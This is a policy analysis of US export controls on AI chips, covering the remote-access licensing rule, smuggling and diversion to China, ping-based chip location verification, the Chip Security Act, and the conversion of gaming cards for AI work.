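An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* uses the same arithmetic to equate the Diffusion Rule's national quota of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Nvidia's newer GB200 has a TPP of about 40,000 per chip, which lowers the threshold to 300 chips, or just over four racks of 72. The 760 H100s need about 1 megawatt of electricity, a tenth of the level at which BIS asked for extra scrutiny in 2025.

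This limit is low for a data centre, but it still allows a significant amount of computing. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. A company with 750 H100s could repeat that run in about five months. It could also rent 750 from each of several unrelated operators, because the rule applies to what each data centre supplies, not to a customer's total. The slow links between sites would make it hard to combine the chips for one training run, but would matter much less for answering users or running many separate experiments.

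The rule is also unclear about whether to count several small tenants together. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese customers rent 100 H100s each, they exceed the threshold only when added together, which is how a cautious operator will count them.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what a shopper or social-media user sees next, because BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. But the exemption again makes the rule depend on a fact that is hard to check, since the operator has to know the workload as well as the customer. A social-media company could rent 5,000 chips for its recommender and train a language model on them at night. Unless the operator monitored the machines, it would have to rely on what the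 customer said was running.

**A change of use after export** can require a licence even if the chips don't move. Suppose a Japanese data centre imports 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, and a year later wants to rent 800 of them to a Chinese laboratory. Nobody had knowledge of this when the chips arrived, so the original exporter needed no licence under the section. The rental would give the laboratory access to 12.6 million TPP, so the owner or operator must now get a licence. BIS treats the new use of the hardware as a transfer within Japan, although it doesn't call the rental itself an export. The declaration therefore has to stay true for as long as the chips are in service.

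The rule also covers data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, which have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or will "face future export restrictions". Only months earlier, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* records, BIS had assured bona fide operators who otherwise complied with the rules that they did not have to stop using chips they already held. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of past deployments contestable.

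The section does not cover data centres in the United States, because putting American chips in them involves no export. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, a newsletter article by the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres there and use them from abroad. American authorities can inspect those sites far more easily, but the computing power reaches the same customers.

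### Headquarters and the five countries

A customer's headquarters is easier to establish than its purpose, but companies can obscure where they are headquartered. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* noted that when BIS corrected its rules in April 2024, it gave no guidance on how to determine a company's headquarters. Enforcement was also uneven. According to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, officials worried in June 2026 that Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries abroad after BIS changed its policy in May 2025. The licence requirement had covered such subsidiaries throughout, so a seller that checked only the delivery address could miss that a sale needed a licence.

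The November rule requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Because the requirement depends on the destination, it applies even if the exporter knows nothing about how the chips will be used. The declaration previously stayed in the seller's files, but it now has to go to BIS before the chips leave.

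*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes monthly reports, which the exporter must file, as a condition of the exclusion for American-owned recipients. American courts can reach an American parent and its records, which is a good reason to trust it further. But the exclusion depends on who owns the data centre, and an American owner may have Chinese tenants, though it would still need a licence under section 744.24 to supply them above the threshold. A Malaysian university with no Chinese connections also has to apply for a licence that an American cloud company in Malaysia does not need.

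### Cost, ignorance and a shortage of inspectors

The most immediate objection is that the rule harms honest trade. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not ship existing orders, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis has tracked 12.58 billion dollars of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of this disruption is intended, since operators that had signed Chinese tenants are among those now trying to sell their chips. The rest is harm to honest trade, and how long it lasts will depend on how fast BIS processes licences.

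BIS's paperwork estimates don't help in judging the burden. It expected the January 2026 policy to bring 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work, or 17 minutes per application. Nobody can describe a Chinese data centre's security, list its remote users and document American supply in that time. Either the estimate covers little more than filling in the form, or BIS expects applications with very little detail.

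A deeper objection is that the system rewards sellers for not investigating their buyers. Section 744.24 applies when the exporter has knowledge, and salespeople with quotas have little reason to seek it. Wilful avoidance legally counts as knowledge, but a prosecutor has to prove it. Trade statistics suggest that many sellers have been deceived or incurious. Nanos and colleagues found that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it first sends them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But the goods arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that fits few products other than AI servers. The buyers of those machines had presumably declared another destination to the sellers.

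Defenders can reply that red flags exist to close this gap. Once BIS has published a list of questions, a seller's failure to ask them is evidence of avoidance, while a seller that asks has the buyer's answer in writing. A false answer is itself an offence, and it is easier to prove that a buyer lied about its address than to prove what it meant to do with the chips. Buyers beyond the reach of American courts can still lose access to controlled American goods, because, as Crowell & Moring point out, BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List even if the company has broken no US law. This deters an established cloud provider much more than a shell company set up for one order, so the checks on ownership and capacity matter most for new customers.

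The shortage of inspectors is harder to answer. In the early 2020s BIS had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia. The November rule gives the agency more declarations to check in that region. BIS did not write the rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Private auditors could do some of the work, as BIS suggested in 2025, although an auditor paid by the seller or the data centre has a motive to be lenient. A good declaration also makes each visit more productive, because it gives the inspector a place to visit and a number to compare the count with. If a company has declared 4,000 chips at one address, an inspector can count them in a day or two.

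## The case for checking chips after sale

Some researchers and lawmakers conclude that a declaration is only as reliable as the later check on it. A buyer who gives a false address risks a penalty only if somebody checks it. Suppose a smuggler would gain $5 million from a shipment if it went undetected and lose $50 million if the authorities found out. Smuggling would be profitable on average as long as the chance of detection was below about 9 per cent, however strict the declaration form.

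A seller's trust in its customers is a poor substitute for checking. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that buyers monitored themselves carefully. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling of computers with Nvidia chips was, regrettably, taking place. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, contrasts the two statements and argues that Nvidia built its business so that it never needed to know where its chips ended up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025.

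Congress's audit agency, GAO (2004), described the traditional check, in which Commerce Department staff visit foreign companies after a shipment to confirm where the goods are and how the companies use them. These visits are rare because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has so few officers abroad. Private audits are not always genuine, and Kozlowskyj's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) lists fake compliance audits among the methods in two smuggling cases that came to light in March 2026. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Hidden trackers work without the buyer's cooperation, but investigators can use them only on shipments they already suspect.

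### Which methods are good enough

The most thorough comparison of the alternatives is CSET's September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It covers five categories of method, including geolocation, which has three main types. The researchers judged each method on four criteria. Roughly, a method is verifiable if the regulator need not take the owner's word for the result, accurate if the result is precise enough to be useful, secure if the owner can't easily cheat, and repeatable if the regulator can run the check again after the chip has had time to move.

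| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site and identifies the chips | Takes a lot of staff time | Yes |
| Ping-based verification | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Needs a network connection and a secret key that stays secret | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | Says little about where the chips normally are | No |
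| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | The owner controls the camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software lists the chips that the owner holds | The owner controls the records | No |
| GPS | The chip receives satellite signals | Walls block the signals, and an owner can fake them | No |
| Network topology | The checker infers a location from the networks the chip connects to | The owner can route traffic through another country | No |

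Feldgoise told Tavenner that all the methods that failed are too weak on security, and that some also aren't verifiable or accurate enough. AI Frontiers explains that GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and that a false signal can make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

The researchers compared the two methods that passed, physical inspections and pings, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. For each scenario, they modelled each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

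CSET found that pings become a better choice as companies deploy more chips, and a rough calculation is consistent with this. Suppose exported AI chips are in 300 data centres abroad and BIS wants to check each centre every month. That takes 3,600 visits a year, or 300 for each of about a dozen officers. Servers can ping the same sites every day, and one more chip adds almost nothing to the cost.

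A result that holds in every scenario is strong evidence within the model, but it does not show how often real smugglers would defeat the pings, because no government has yet run such a system against them. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects the system to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' expenses. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. According to the study, location verification also has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

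Inspections remain useful because an inspector can find things a server can't, such as chips that are switched off or still in their boxes. CSET therefore wants inspectors to follow up the leads that pings produce. An inspector doesn't have to examine every chip. If a site has declared 4,000 chips and 400 are missing, a random sample of 50 from the declared list will include at least one missing chip more than 99 per cent of the time. If only 40 are missing, the sample has to be about 290 to have a 95 per cent chance of including a missing chip. The inspector has to choose the sample and check the identity of each chip in it, because an operator could otherwise fill the gaps with borrowed or dummy hardware.

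### How a ping limits where a chip can be

A ping is a short message that asks for a reply, and the time that the reply takes puts an upper limit on distance. A check has five steps:

1. A trusted organisation sets up "landmark" servers in places whose location it has confirmed, for instance by renting space in commercial data centres.
2. A landmark sends the chip a new random number, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
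3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark records the time and checks the signature to confirm which chip replied.
5. The organisation converts the time into a maximum distance, compares the result with the chip's declared location, and repeats the check later.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to travel out and back, so each millisecond allows at most 100 km of distance:

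maximum distance in km = 100 × reply time in milliseconds.

Suppose a buyer has declared that a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. If the chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler might use a chain of radio links, which carry signals through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, but the reply would still take at least 17 milliseconds. If the server is in the right place, a fast reply therefore shows that the chip physically cannot be in Shenzhen. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who favours the method, makes the same point with a Malaysian example in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

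A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. A chip in Shenzhen might take 40 milliseconds to answer, but so might a chip in Johor whose traffic passes through a busy firewall or takes a long detour. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the test can easily mistake a nearby chip for a distant one, but not the reverse. The checker can reduce these false alarms by pinging a chip hundreds of times and keeping the fastest reply, because congestion varies from moment to moment.

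Singapore is an easy case because China is far away. Hanoi is only about 860 km from Shenzhen and 140 km from the Chinese border. A chip that replies to a Hanoi server within 10 milliseconds could be on either side of the border, and only a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds would rule out China completely. Few chips outside the Hanoi area could reply that quickly, so Vietnam would need many more landmarks than Malaysia for the same confidence.

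The time the chip takes to sign the ping makes the problem worse, since every millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance. Semiconductor Engineering describes a security layer that signs the ping and returns it as quickly as possible. One engineer it quotes says this can tell North America from north-east Asia "to a limited degree".

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers a software-only version of location verification feasible and relatively cheap. It describes the method as a way for owners to make a verifiable claim about roughly where their chips are, not as a way to monitor owners against their will. BIS has already accepted the idea in principle. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, applicants for the national validated end-user status of January 2025 had to be able to verify that their chips were still in the approved country,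 and BIS named delay-based verification as one way to do so.

### Where the chip is supposed to be

A chip's location is useful only if the regulator knows where the chip ought to be. A check that places a chip in Johor is a reason to investigate if the chip's declared site is in Norway, but not if a Johor data centre declared it. A registry would record where each chip should be. Each entry would hold the chip's serial number and public key, its owner, its declared site and the date of its last check. The owner would have to update the entry whenever the chip was sold or moved.

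BIS has no such registry, but CNAS (2025) argues that BIS could use its existing powers to require a notice of every export, reexport and change of owner of a controlled chip. That would give it most of the same information. To deal with resale, CSET proposes that one body track every chip's intended location. If responsibility passed from each owner to the next, a smuggler could sell the chips to a shell company that then disappeared, and nobody would be left to report them missing. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, because a chip seller has a conflict of interest when it checks its own customers.

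Checks can reveal false entries in a registry, which would otherwise be only a bigger collection of declarations. If the registry lists 3,000 chips at an address and checks confirm only 1,200, BIS knows whom to ask about the other 1,800.

Nvidia has software that can produce part of this information. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. It probably can't in its current form, because customers run it for their own benefit and a smuggler has no reason to switch it on. Someone would have to require its use and send the signed results to an outsider for it to work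 as a check on customers.

People disagree about how hard that would be. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that compulsory chip tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill the association was opposing, recalls that Nvidia's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", although they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, but his account is plausible because Nvidia has told others that its GPUs can already collect the necessary data. The association's objection that tracking is untested is harder to dismiss, since a prototype can show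 that a chip replies to pings, but measuring how many chips would raise false alarms requires a large deployment.

### The Chip Security Act

The bill is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Kozlowskyj reports the committee's vote as approval by Congress, but neither chamber had voted on the bill.

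Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add three chip bills. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. It requires businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act among the bills whose language the text uses. As of 9 December the House expected to vote within days, so the tracking requirements were close to becoming law.

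The fullest public account of how the Act would work is a version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered as an amendment to the defence bill in June, though negotiators may have changed some details since. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets this timetable for the Commerce Department:

| Time after the Act becomes law | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 210 days | The department recommends "chip security mechanisms" to Congress |
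| 270 days | It proposes regulations |
| 1 year | It issues the final rule, and covered chips need a mechanism when someone exports them or transfers them abroad |
| 2 years | It reports on whether stronger mechanisms are worthwhile |
| Up to 4 years | It may make the stronger mechanisms compulsory |

A chip security mechanism is anything that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. It can be physical or use software, firmware or hardware. Options include periodic audits or inventories at the approved site and ping-based verification through trusted landmarks. A company headquartered in the United States that has kept continuous and secure control of its chips could instead periodically confirm in writing that it can account for all of them. The department could vary the required mechanisms by region and company.

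The written confirmation would probably not meet CSET's criteria, because the regulator would again be relying on the owner's word. It makes sense for a large American cloud company that runs its own buildings and has a lot to lose. Any other company that the department considers reliable can also use it, so its value depends on how strictly the department judges reliability.

The bill has weakened as it has moved through Congress. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the deadline for the first mechanisms has moved from 180 days to a year. The committee's March version also said that the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, while Huizenga's June version says the rule "may include" one. Without that duty, a company that discovered its chips were missing would have less reason to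 report it. The department could also waive the requirements if it found that they burdened American competitiveness too much, although it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

The longer deadline is easier to defend. Avellar's IAPS guide for policymakers includes only feasible, cost-effective verification methods that can be put in place in about a year. If that estimate is realistic, 180 days would have been tight even for simple methods. Rehman's complaint about audits is more serious. The bill describes them as "periodic", which permits visits on a known schedule, and an operator who knows the date can bring chips back for the day. The department could correct this by requiring surprise visits in its regulations, which the bill does not prevent.

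Huizenga's version lets the department record each covered chip's location and current end user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply that information. This amounts to an optional registry. Rehman wants it to be compulsory, and the case for that is strong because pings and audits both require a list of where the chips should be.

The June text also does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or location verification that needs new hardware. It does not apply to chips inside the United States, and it does not direct the department to cover products that are "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". That phrase repeats Note 2 almost word for word, so the vendor's designation would determine which chips anyone has to track. An exporter would have to be able to account for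 an L40S but probably not for an RTX 4090, although both fall under paragraph .a.

### Device keys, offline chips and older stock

Engineers' objections to pings mostly concern three kinds of chip: those whose key a smuggler has copied, those that never connect to the internet, and those that vendors sold before the rules began. (Objections about privacy, back doors and lost sales apply even to a system that works perfectly, and are a separate matter.)

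If a smuggler copies a chip's secret key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia can answer pings for a chip in Shenzhen with fast, correctly signed replies. Each chip has its own key, so hiding 1,000 chips means extracting 1,000 keys. That is reassuring if each extraction takes days of laboratory work, but much less so if someone finds a software flaw that reveals the keys of a whole product line. Extracting each key would then take almost no work until Nvidia fixed the flaw, and smugglers would not install the fix. An inspector could still discover the trick by visiting the declared site and finding one computer instead of 1,000 chips, which is a good reason to keep some random visits even to sites whose pings look perfect.

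Some legitimate data centres have no internet connection, for security reasons, so their chips can't answer an outside server. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies that on-site audits can cover these sites. A smuggler can also disconnect the chips, so a diverted chip will usually stop reporting rather than report from Shenzhen. BIS will still have a lead, because it will know which buyer last had the chip and roughly when it disappeared.

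Chips can go silent for many innocent reasons, including breakdowns, repairs and unfinished buildings. If one million chips were in the system and 1 per cent were silent in a given month, BIS would have 10,000 silent chips to explain. It could use the pattern to decide which to investigate, because broken chips are scattered across many sites, while chips in a diverted shipment tend to go silent all at once or never respond. BIS could therefore ignore a few silent chips at each of 300 sites and visit a site where 2,000 went silent in the same week.

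The case is weakest for older chips. The Act's requirement would take effect when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would not reach a chip that stays with the same owner in the same country. Legitimate resale would bring some older chips into the system, and a software-only method could work on models such as the H100. But nobody who holds smuggled chips will install the software, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equal to 660,000 H100s had already reached China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Older chips become less important every year as newer ones replace them, but the system would do little about the existing stock for several years.

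### The right building and the wrong customer

Even if location verification works, it can establish only that a declared building contains the declared chips. A declaration of use also names a user, who can be anywhere. Suppose a data centre in Johor has declared 2,000 H100s, every chip responds within 2 milliseconds, and a surprise inspection finds all 2,000 in their racks. If the operator rents them to a start-up registered in Singapore, which gives the passwords to an AI developer in Beijing, the chips will still respond within 2 milliseconds because none of them has moved.

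Supporters of the Act present this limit as an advantage. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that location software would not reveal which models the chips are training or what data they are processing. That should reassure honest owners, but it also means the software can't detect an undeclared tenant. The law has to rely on the operator for that, as the remote-access rule of November 2026 already does. The defence bill would add a licence requirement for remote access, according to Shepardson and Freifeld, but any licence condition about tenants would have to be checked separately.

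Better location checks could make this gap more important, because if smuggling chips becomes harder and renting them abroad remains easy, Chinese developers will prefer to rent. That would be some improvement for regulators, since the chips would stay in a country where American officials may be able to visit them and where the operator can cut off a tenant, but the developers would still get the computing power.

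Checks could also extend from the building to the work inside it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes placing a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device would record the time and a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if any of the data changes. A verifier could later ask the operator to show that its declared workloads account for that traffic. The verifier would not have to read everything, but the operator would have to keep the data or be able to recreate it. This is a considerable burden, because a connection running constantly at 100 gigabits per second carries more than a million gigabytes a day.

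David (in Somerville) (2026) acknowledges in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey otherwise hopeful about such tools, that they are not ready for use. Even a finished version would compare the traffic with the work the operator had declared. If the Singapore start-up declared that it was training a language model, and the developer in Beijing used the start-up's account to train that model, the record would match the declaration.

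## Can consumer cards do a data centre's work?

The Chip Security Act would exclude gaming cards from its tracking requirements, and Note 2 removes most of them from entry 3A090. Both exclusions are based on the assumption that gaming cards are poor substitutes for data-centre chips. If they were good substitutes, a company that couldn't get data-centre chips could buy gaming cards instead, which would defeat the purpose of the designation. Much of the disagreement between those who would keep the designation and those who would control every fast chip is about how well gaming cards can replace data-centre chips.

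### Gaming cards in server racks

Chinese workshops have been converting gaming cards for AI work since at least 2023. The main obstacle is the cards' size. Some RTX 4090s take up four slots in a computer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*. The workshops give the card a slimmer board and a blower, a fan that pushes hot air straight out of the back, so that it takes up only two slots. Up to eight of these converted cards fit in one server.

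The first wave of repurposing gaming cards for AI followed the October 2023 rule, which brought the RTX 4090 under export control. According to Sumability's news summary *Chinese Factories Repurposing Thousands of Nvidia Gaming GPUs for AI Use*, the manager of one factory said it took apart more than 4,000 of the cards in December, up from 1,000 in November. The hardware news site Wccftech put prices at close to $10,000, about six times the list price.

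In 2025 the workshops moved on to the RTX 5090. Its TPP is above 4,800, so an exporter to China needs a licence or the NAC exception, and Nvidia made the RTX 5090D for that market. Yet Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes a video by Ajian Talk, on the Chinese video site Bilibili, that shows stacks of boxed, ordinary RTX 5090s and the assembly line where a Shenzhen company called CT converts them. Wccftech explained that businesses wanted the ordinary card because it keeps its full AI capability. TechPowerUp (2025) described a converted RTX 5090D that April, so the Chinese version was still good enough for some buyers.

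More footage came out through the Hong Kong site HKEPC in October 2026. Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026) identified cards from ASUS, Gigabyte, PNY and Nvidia's own line in it. Nobody has a good count of the conversions. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) repeats an estimate of thousands a day, based on the leaked footage, but Kicevski (2026), in *RTX 5090 Cards Are Being Rebuilt for AI Server Racks*, points out that the video doesn't establish how many cards the factory handles. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) documents independent repair shops that modify cards by hand, and these conversions are even harder to count.

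The conversion rate is uncertain, and it greatly affects the total. A single factory converting 4,000 RTX 5090s a month would produce 48,000 a year, with the combined TPP of about 20,000 H100s. That is around 1 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI's estimates imply China had at the end of 2025. At 2,000 cards a day, a year's output would be about 15 per cent. The higher rate could not last long, because Nvidia has reportedly stopped making the RTX 5090.

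Prices are better documented. The card's list price was $1,999 in January 2025. Patrizio (2026), in *Can Nvidia's GeForce gaming GPU really be repurposed for AI computing?*, reports that it sold for more than $5,000 in some markets by September 2026. Fox and Lion report that a month later, custom models started at $8,500. AI demand probably explains much of the increase, though a halt in production would also raise prices.

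System builders were using the RTX 5090 in place of Nvidia's RTX 6000, a workstation card with similar arithmetic speed and three times the memory. Patrizio gives the RTX 6000's average price as $12,000 to $15,000, and GamesRadar+'s *The GeForce RTX 5090 isn't a "gaming GPU"* gives $16,000. The clearest evidence of substitution therefore involves a professional card that, like the RTX 5090, has no fast links. It doesn't show that anyone is replacing the large systems on which leading companies train their models.

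Some workshops also add memory. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* mentions earlier conversions that raised the RTX 4090 and RTX 3090 to 48 gigabytes each, and describes a September 2026 listing for an RTX 5090 with 96 gigabytes instead of 32, at $3,888. Such a card is technically plausible, since the RTX 6000 has the same amount, but the price is oddly low. It was 35 per cent below the American price of an unmodified RTX 5090, and a workshop that paid close to the American price for the card would lose money even before buying the extra memory. The listing is therefore weak evidence that anyone can buy these cards in quantity.

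### The IAPS forecast

The 2024 study by IAPS tried to work out how far a determined buyer could take this. It combined simulations with published research and interviews with experts in distributed computing. The buyer is a "stockpiler", a group of Chinese actors that collects as many high-end consumer GPUs as it can by 2035:

- **Baseline.** The stockpiler imports cards legally and avoids provoking stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly worked and policy on consumer GPUs changed little.
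- **Massive investment.** The stockpiler spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible, because BIS would probably respond to imports on that scale, and used it as an upper bound.
- **Improved enforcement.** The stockpiler can buy fewer cards legally and has to get others through illicit trade.

A well-resourced effort could yield hundreds of thousands or even millions of GPUs within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could reduce that number by a factor of about three. IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035, so the ratio would grow by roughly 5 per cent a year.

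The stockpile would be enough to quickly replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Within five years, it could train a model using as much computing power as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so a stockpiler on that schedule could have matched it about four years after its release. IAPS also expected the stockpile to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips.

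This threat was significant but not overwhelming, so the recommendations were moderate. BIS was to keep the designation for the time being, monitor where consumer GPUs went, and refuse licence exceptions both to companies on its restricted lists and for any future card highly suitable for large AI workloads. Exporters would have to commit to proper checks on their customers as a condition of using an exception. Congress was to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to the $223 million BIS had requested.

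Refusing exceptions would do little to stop the trade seen since then. According to an HKEPC post that GamesRadar+ reproduces, Chinese companies buy RTX 5090s in various places and build them into AI workstations, so BIS probably never receives a notice for many of the cards. Checks on distributors would do more, but would still miss someone who buys ten cards at a time from ordinary shops.

### How the gap has changed

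The table compares the RTX 5090 with two data-centre chips, using figures for the latter from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

| | RTX 5090 | H100 (2022) | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training arithmetic, trillions of 16-bit operations per second | about 210 | 990 | 2,250 |
| Memory, GB | 32 | 80 | 192 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 1,792 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| Connection to other chips, GB/s | 128 | 900 | 1,800 |

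The RTX 5090's TPP of 6,700 implies about 420 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, twice the figure in the table. The difference comes from how the chip adds up its results. Training usually keeps the running total in 32 bits so that rounding errors don't build up, and *Puro-2B* (2026) explains that the RTX 5090 is artificially limited to half speed in this mode. The limit is a mild AI equivalent of Nvidia's old mining limiter, although GamesRadar+ predicted that Nvidia would not make one. TPP doesn't reflect the limit because the formula uses the highest result, so the export rules overstate the card's speed in ordinary training by a factor of about two.

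According to their specifications, the H100 does the arithmetic used in training almost five times as fast as the RTX 5090, and the B200 almost 11 times as fast. Their memory bandwidth is 1.9 and 4.5 times as high. The IAPS estimate of a threefold gap in 2025 is therefore reasonable for the H100, but the B200 may already have passed the fivefold gap that IAPS expected in 2035. Only a large training run on each kind of chip could show the actual gap.

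The price advantage has shrunk as well. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the price of an H100 as $25,000 to $30,000. At the midpoint of that range, a dollar spent on RTX 5090s buys the following multiple of what it buys in H100s:

| Price of an RTX 5090 | TPP per dollar | Training arithmetic per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (list price) | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
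| $5,000 (September 2026) | 2.3 times | 1.2 times |
| $8,500 (October 2026) | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |

At the list price, the TPP figure falls within the three-to-six-times range that IAPS gave in 2024. At $8,500, the gaming card is worse value than an H100 for ordinary training, before counting servers and electricity.

But buyers in China face different prices. Mujtaba (2026) reports in *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* that black-market Blackwell systems cost $1.1 million, twice the original price. If such a system holds eight B200s, as Nvidia's standard server does, an RTX 5090 at $8,500 still provides about 1.5 times as much training arithmetic per dollar. The gaming card is attractive there largely because controls have made data-centre systems so expensive.

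IAPS thought that demand for gaming cards would depend mainly on China's own chips, which it expected to be about as fast as high-end consumer GPUs. Those chips have turned out faster. Huawei rates its Ascend 910C, from 2025, at about 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second, more than three times the RTX 5090's training rate, with 128 gigabytes of memory. But China doesn't seem to have enough of its own chips. In November 2026, Downing reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that rented Nvidia chips abroad and Nvidia cards that comply with the export rules were both running short. Some buyers may also avoid Huawei because Nvidia's chips have better software.

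Licensed H200s could change this faster than Huawei could. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* considers a maximum of 890,000 chips, which would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected 2026 baseline. Matching those chips in TPP alone would take about 2.1 million RTX 5090s. If BIS approved sales close to that scale, few large companies would have much reason to use converted gaming cards.

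### Training the largest models

The disadvantages of gaming cards combine when a model is too big for one server of them. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameters themselves and the running records used to adjust them. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 gigabytes before any data goes in. Six B200s can hold that in one server, with fast links between them. The same job needs 35 RTX 5090s spread over five servers, and much of the communication between cards has to go through an ordinary network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends H100 or B200 servers with fast links for training models of this size, with at least eight H100s in each H100 server.

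Leading companies use even larger units. Nvidia's GB200 system links 72 chips in a rack at the B200's full 1,800 gigabytes per second, and the company has announced twice that speed for its next generation, Rubin. Gaming cards have no comparable links. Engineers can reduce the traffic between chips, but this takes time and usually sacrifices some of the chips' speed.

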